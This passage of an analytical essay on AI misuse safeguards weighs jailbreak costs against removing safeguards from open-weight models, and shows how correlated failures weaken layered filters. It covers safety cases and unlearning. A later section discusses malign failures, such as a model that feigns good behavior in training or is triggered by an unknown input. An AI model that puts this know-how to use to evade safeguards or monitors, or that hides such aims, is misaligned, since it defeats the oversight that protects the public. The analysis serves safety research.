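These are the costs of running a model that complies. Getting a well-defended model to comply can become harder at the same time, as it did when the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to hours.

Sharing an attack on a hosted model also helps the developer find the attack. In the plan Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer updates the safeguards every 24 hours using jailbreaks that people post online or submit for a reward. It also buys jailbreaks on the black market once they are cheap enough for a novice to afford. Attackers then have a reason to keep a jailbreak secret, so others have to find their own.

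Whether an attacker needs only one success depends on the harm. A single reply may reveal a password, but OpenAI's point about monitoring applies to a weapons project that needs weeks of advice, where one failure could ruin the attacker's plan.

An attacker who can train the model can also add a behavior that was absent. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered models took about 17 hours on two GPUs. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the computing cost about $100, while the universal jailbreak that took seven hours cost about $1,400 in expert time. The filtered models were small and the $100 doesn't include the training data, but the comparison shows that an absent behavior in an open model can cost less to obtain than a hidden one in a hosted model. Training also gets cheaper over time, and anyone who retrains the model can publish it. Absence still helps because somebody has to supply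 the missing knowledge, which a novice may not have or recognize.

### One attacker or a thousand users

Suppose it costs $20,000 in expert time, data and computing to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and $5 to run the modified model for one project. An attacker working alone pays $20,005. If a thousand people shared the cost of the modification equally, each would pay $25. In practice, one person is more likely to pay for the modification and publish the result, so everyone else pays $5. The second row shows the same costs if the developer makes the safeguards ten times as expensive to remove.

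| Cost of removing the safeguards | Alone | Split among 1,000 users | For someone who downloads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $20,005 | $25 | $5 |
| $200,000 | $200,005 | $205 | $5 |

People who download the modified model don't pay the extra $180,000, so it protects anyone only if it deters everyone who might otherwise publish such a model. The developer therefore has to raise the cost above the budget of the most determined publisher, not just that of a typical attacker. That publisher may be a hobbyist with no harmful purpose.

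Users also have to find the modified model before they can download it, which takes some effort. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take copies down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) considers this a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. Removing the safeguards takes one person's work, once, but takedowns add effort for every user who doesn't already have a copy.

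### Hosted and open-weight models

Making bad behavior harder to elicit is most likely to be enough for hosted models, because the company can watch how people use the model, ban accounts, fix weaknesses and withdraw access. AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses these options. Even a free update may not help, because nobody has to install it.

The safeguards that remain are often weak. AISI got around DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison, though GLM-5.2 may be more resistant to jailbreaks than other Chinese open models.

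Open models also limit what safeguards on hosted models can achieve, because an attacker doesn't need to jailbreak a hosted model once an open model with weak safeguards can do the same work. By one measure, open models are now about three months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on December 3, 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a public closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. AI companies may also have reached that score earlier with private models.

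Other measures give longer gaps. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate. For hacking, AISI found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the hacking gap at six to seven months. The overall gap is short, but only AISI's figures suggest that it is closing.

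*Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes a release gap from the time a particular attacker needs to switch to a substitute and from the time until someone carries out an attack or puts a fix in place. A skilled group might switch to a new open model within a day, while a novice might need weeks to get it running.

The gap gives defenders time, which helps more against some harms than others. A few months may be enough to fix a flaw in a web browser, but not to develop and distribute a vaccine. People also disagree about who benefits when the gap closes. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, and its chief executive believes a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics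 in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Developers who publish weights have a much stronger reason to remove harmful knowledge rather than just make it hard to find, because only protections built into the weights come with every copy of the model. But even perfect removal from one open model won't stop an attacker who can download another model of similar ability that still has the knowledge.

### Do layers multiply the cost?

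Companies put several safeguards around a hosted model, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. How much this adds to the attacker's work depends on whether the safeguards miss the same prompts. Suppose two filters each let through one in 100 of an attacker's prompts. About one in 10,000 will get past both if the filters fail independently, but one in 100 still will if they miss the same prompts.

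| Situation | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|
| The filters fail independently, and the attacker sees only whether a prompt passes both | 10,000 |
| The attacker can beat each filter separately and combine the two solutions | About 200 |
| The same prompts beat both filters | 100 |

The second filter multiplies the cost by 100 in the first row, only doubles it in the second, and adds nothing in the third.

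*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) makes the same point about the chance of failure. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time and fail independently, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10 percent, the same as with one safeguard.

Most real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. Reliability engineers have a simple way to describe them, which *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) mentions in its review of earlier work. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause common to all the components. If each of *k* safeguards fails with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

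β·*p* + [(1 − β)·*p*]^*k*

With ten safeguards, a *p* of 10 percent and a β of 0.2, the second term is almost zero and the result is 2 percent. That is far better than 10 percent, but 200 million times higher than it would be if the safeguards failed independently. Adding another hundred safeguards with the same common weakness wouldn't noticeably lower the result. Using safeguards from different companies may not help much either, since *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* cites research in which models from different vendors gave the same answer in most cases where both were wrong.

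In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked six safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an older open model, first one at a time and then all together. They used 100 harmful requests and ran each attack three times. The best safeguard let 65 percent of the attacks through on its own. If the safeguards failed independently, multiplying their separate rates would give the share of attacks that get through all six, about 14 percent. The measured share was 57 percent.

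The multiplication fails badly because five of the six safeguards stopped almost nothing. Even without safeguards, the attack succeeded only 74 percent of the time, since it was hard to get the model itself to answer some requests. Multiplying the rates counts that difficulty six times. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried a more careful prediction, counting only the requests that had succeeded against each safeguard separately, but the result, 47 percent, was still too low.

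A seventh safeguard, a classifier that reads prompts and replies, let through only 3 percent on its own. Adding the other six lowered this to 2 percent, but all seven together refused 83 percent of a set of harmless requests, compared with 8 percent for the unprotected model. The classifier alone let through 19 percent when another language model rewrote the requests, even though this attack made only about a thirtieth as many tries. These are small, old models, so the percentages don't carry over to today's hosted systems, but they do show that a company has to attack the whole system to find out how strong it is.

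### Two kinds of safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A developer can argue that the model can't do the dangerous thing (an inability case), or accept that it can and argue that the safeguards will prevent misuse (a mitigation-based case). The argument that a higher cost is enough is a mitigation-based case. Clymer and colleagues start from a model that could give attackers meaningful help without its safeguards, so they can't make an inability case.

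The evidence for inability usually comes from proxy tests like WMDP-Bio, but an unlearned model can score poorly on these tests while its weights still contain the knowledge. An inability case for such a model would be mistaken, though the same results could support part of a case based on cost. Data filtering supports an inability case better because the developer can also point to what was left out of the training data.

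*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) lists ways to go wrong when arguing that an AI system is unable to hack. In one, the people who designed the test had already assumed that AI systems lack the ability, so the test can't support that conclusion. In another, the main claim uses a word in a stricter sense than the evidence supports. The same mistake is easy to make with the word "removed" if the evidence shows only that a model stopped giving the answer to ordinary prompts.

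A safety case based on cost needs regular maintenance. Clymer and colleagues expect the developer to keep testing the safeguards after release and to correct any excessive risk within a month. The developer of an open-weight model can't do that, so its case has to cover attacks invented years later. An inability case lasts longer, but it has to cover what the model can do after fine-tuning or with dangerous papers in its prompt.

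### When nobody is searching

This all assumes that a person wants the harmful behavior and has to work for it. A model might also cause harm while pursuing an aim it picked up during training. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a failure malign if the system keeps acting competently but for a purpose nobody intended. In a benign failure, the system handles a new situation badly or serves an outside attacker. A jailbreak is benign in this sense, however much damage it does, because the harmful aim comes from the user.

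Making a malign failure harder to elicit doesn't deter anyone, because nobody is trying to elicit it. The risk depends on how often the inputs that trigger it occur in ordinary use. If one prompt in a billion triggers the failure and the model answers a billion prompts a day, the failure will happen about once a day. Even a billion tests without a failure wouldn't rule out a rate of three in a billion. The essay *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts Christiano's requirement that a model *always* behave acceptably, while its usefulness has to be high only on average.

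Testers may also be unable to produce the input. In an example from Christiano, the model behaves well until it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, such as the factors of an enormous number. Proposed factors are easy to check by multiplying them, but finding the right ones is extremely hard, so testers can't show the model a correct solution. The model could still encounter one after release if somebody solves the puzzle. This resembles a backdoor whose trigger the defender doesn't know, except that there may be no attacker who knows it either.

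Christiano also sees some reason for hope. Training makes a model competent only in the ways it uses during training, so a competent failure must rely on parts of the model that were already active then. Researchers who understood those parts might find the problem without finding the input that triggers it. But nobody can yet guarantee that inspecting those parts would reveal every failure.

Even if a model has a bad aim, a monitor could still block the harmful action. But extra layers of defense may share the same weaknesses here too. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions under which a method might fail. Three methods that train a model on feedback, from people, another AI or a weaker supervisor, shared five of these conditions, including one where the model learns early on to feign good behavior. Letting two AIs debate before a human judge would complement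 editing a model's internal representations, because only one condition threatened both methods, which was that good behavior in training might generalize dangerously to new situations. Dung and Mai reached these judgments by reasoning, not by experiment, and describe them as exploratory.

For malign failures, making the behavior rarer helps only in proportion to how much rarer it becomes, and hiding it from testers can make things worse. For the behavior to be absent, the model would have to have never acquired the aim behind it. That is harder to check than missing knowledge, because testers have no set of questions with known correct answers for an aim.

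### Kind or degree

Siddiqui and colleagues want developers to set hard limits on what a model can do, which no context or attacker could overcome, but they expect developers to make significant progress toward this goal without fully achieving it. The experiments also support treating the difference between absent behavior and behavior that takes an attacker a lot of work to recover as one of degree, although the goal of hard limits makes it sound like a difference in kind. UNDO's adjustable robustness lets a developer produce models at many points between an ordinary unlearned model and an oracle. The ratio R puts all of them on one scale, on which 0.5 means that the attacker saves half the training.

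In practice, the difference is therefore one of degree, and an R near 1 may be good enough. A lower R for a skill that is hard to learn may even be safer than an R of 1 for an easy one. If an oracle takes 100 steps to learn one skill and 100,000 to learn another, a model with an R of 1 for the first is much less safe than one with an R of 0.5 for the second.

Even a cleaned model near the end of the scale gives less assurance than one that never saw the data. An R of 0.9 reflects only the best training methods that testers have tried, and someone may later find a method that brings it down to 0.1. A model that never saw the data has no hidden knowledge to recover, though better methods can reduce the amount of training needed to teach it.
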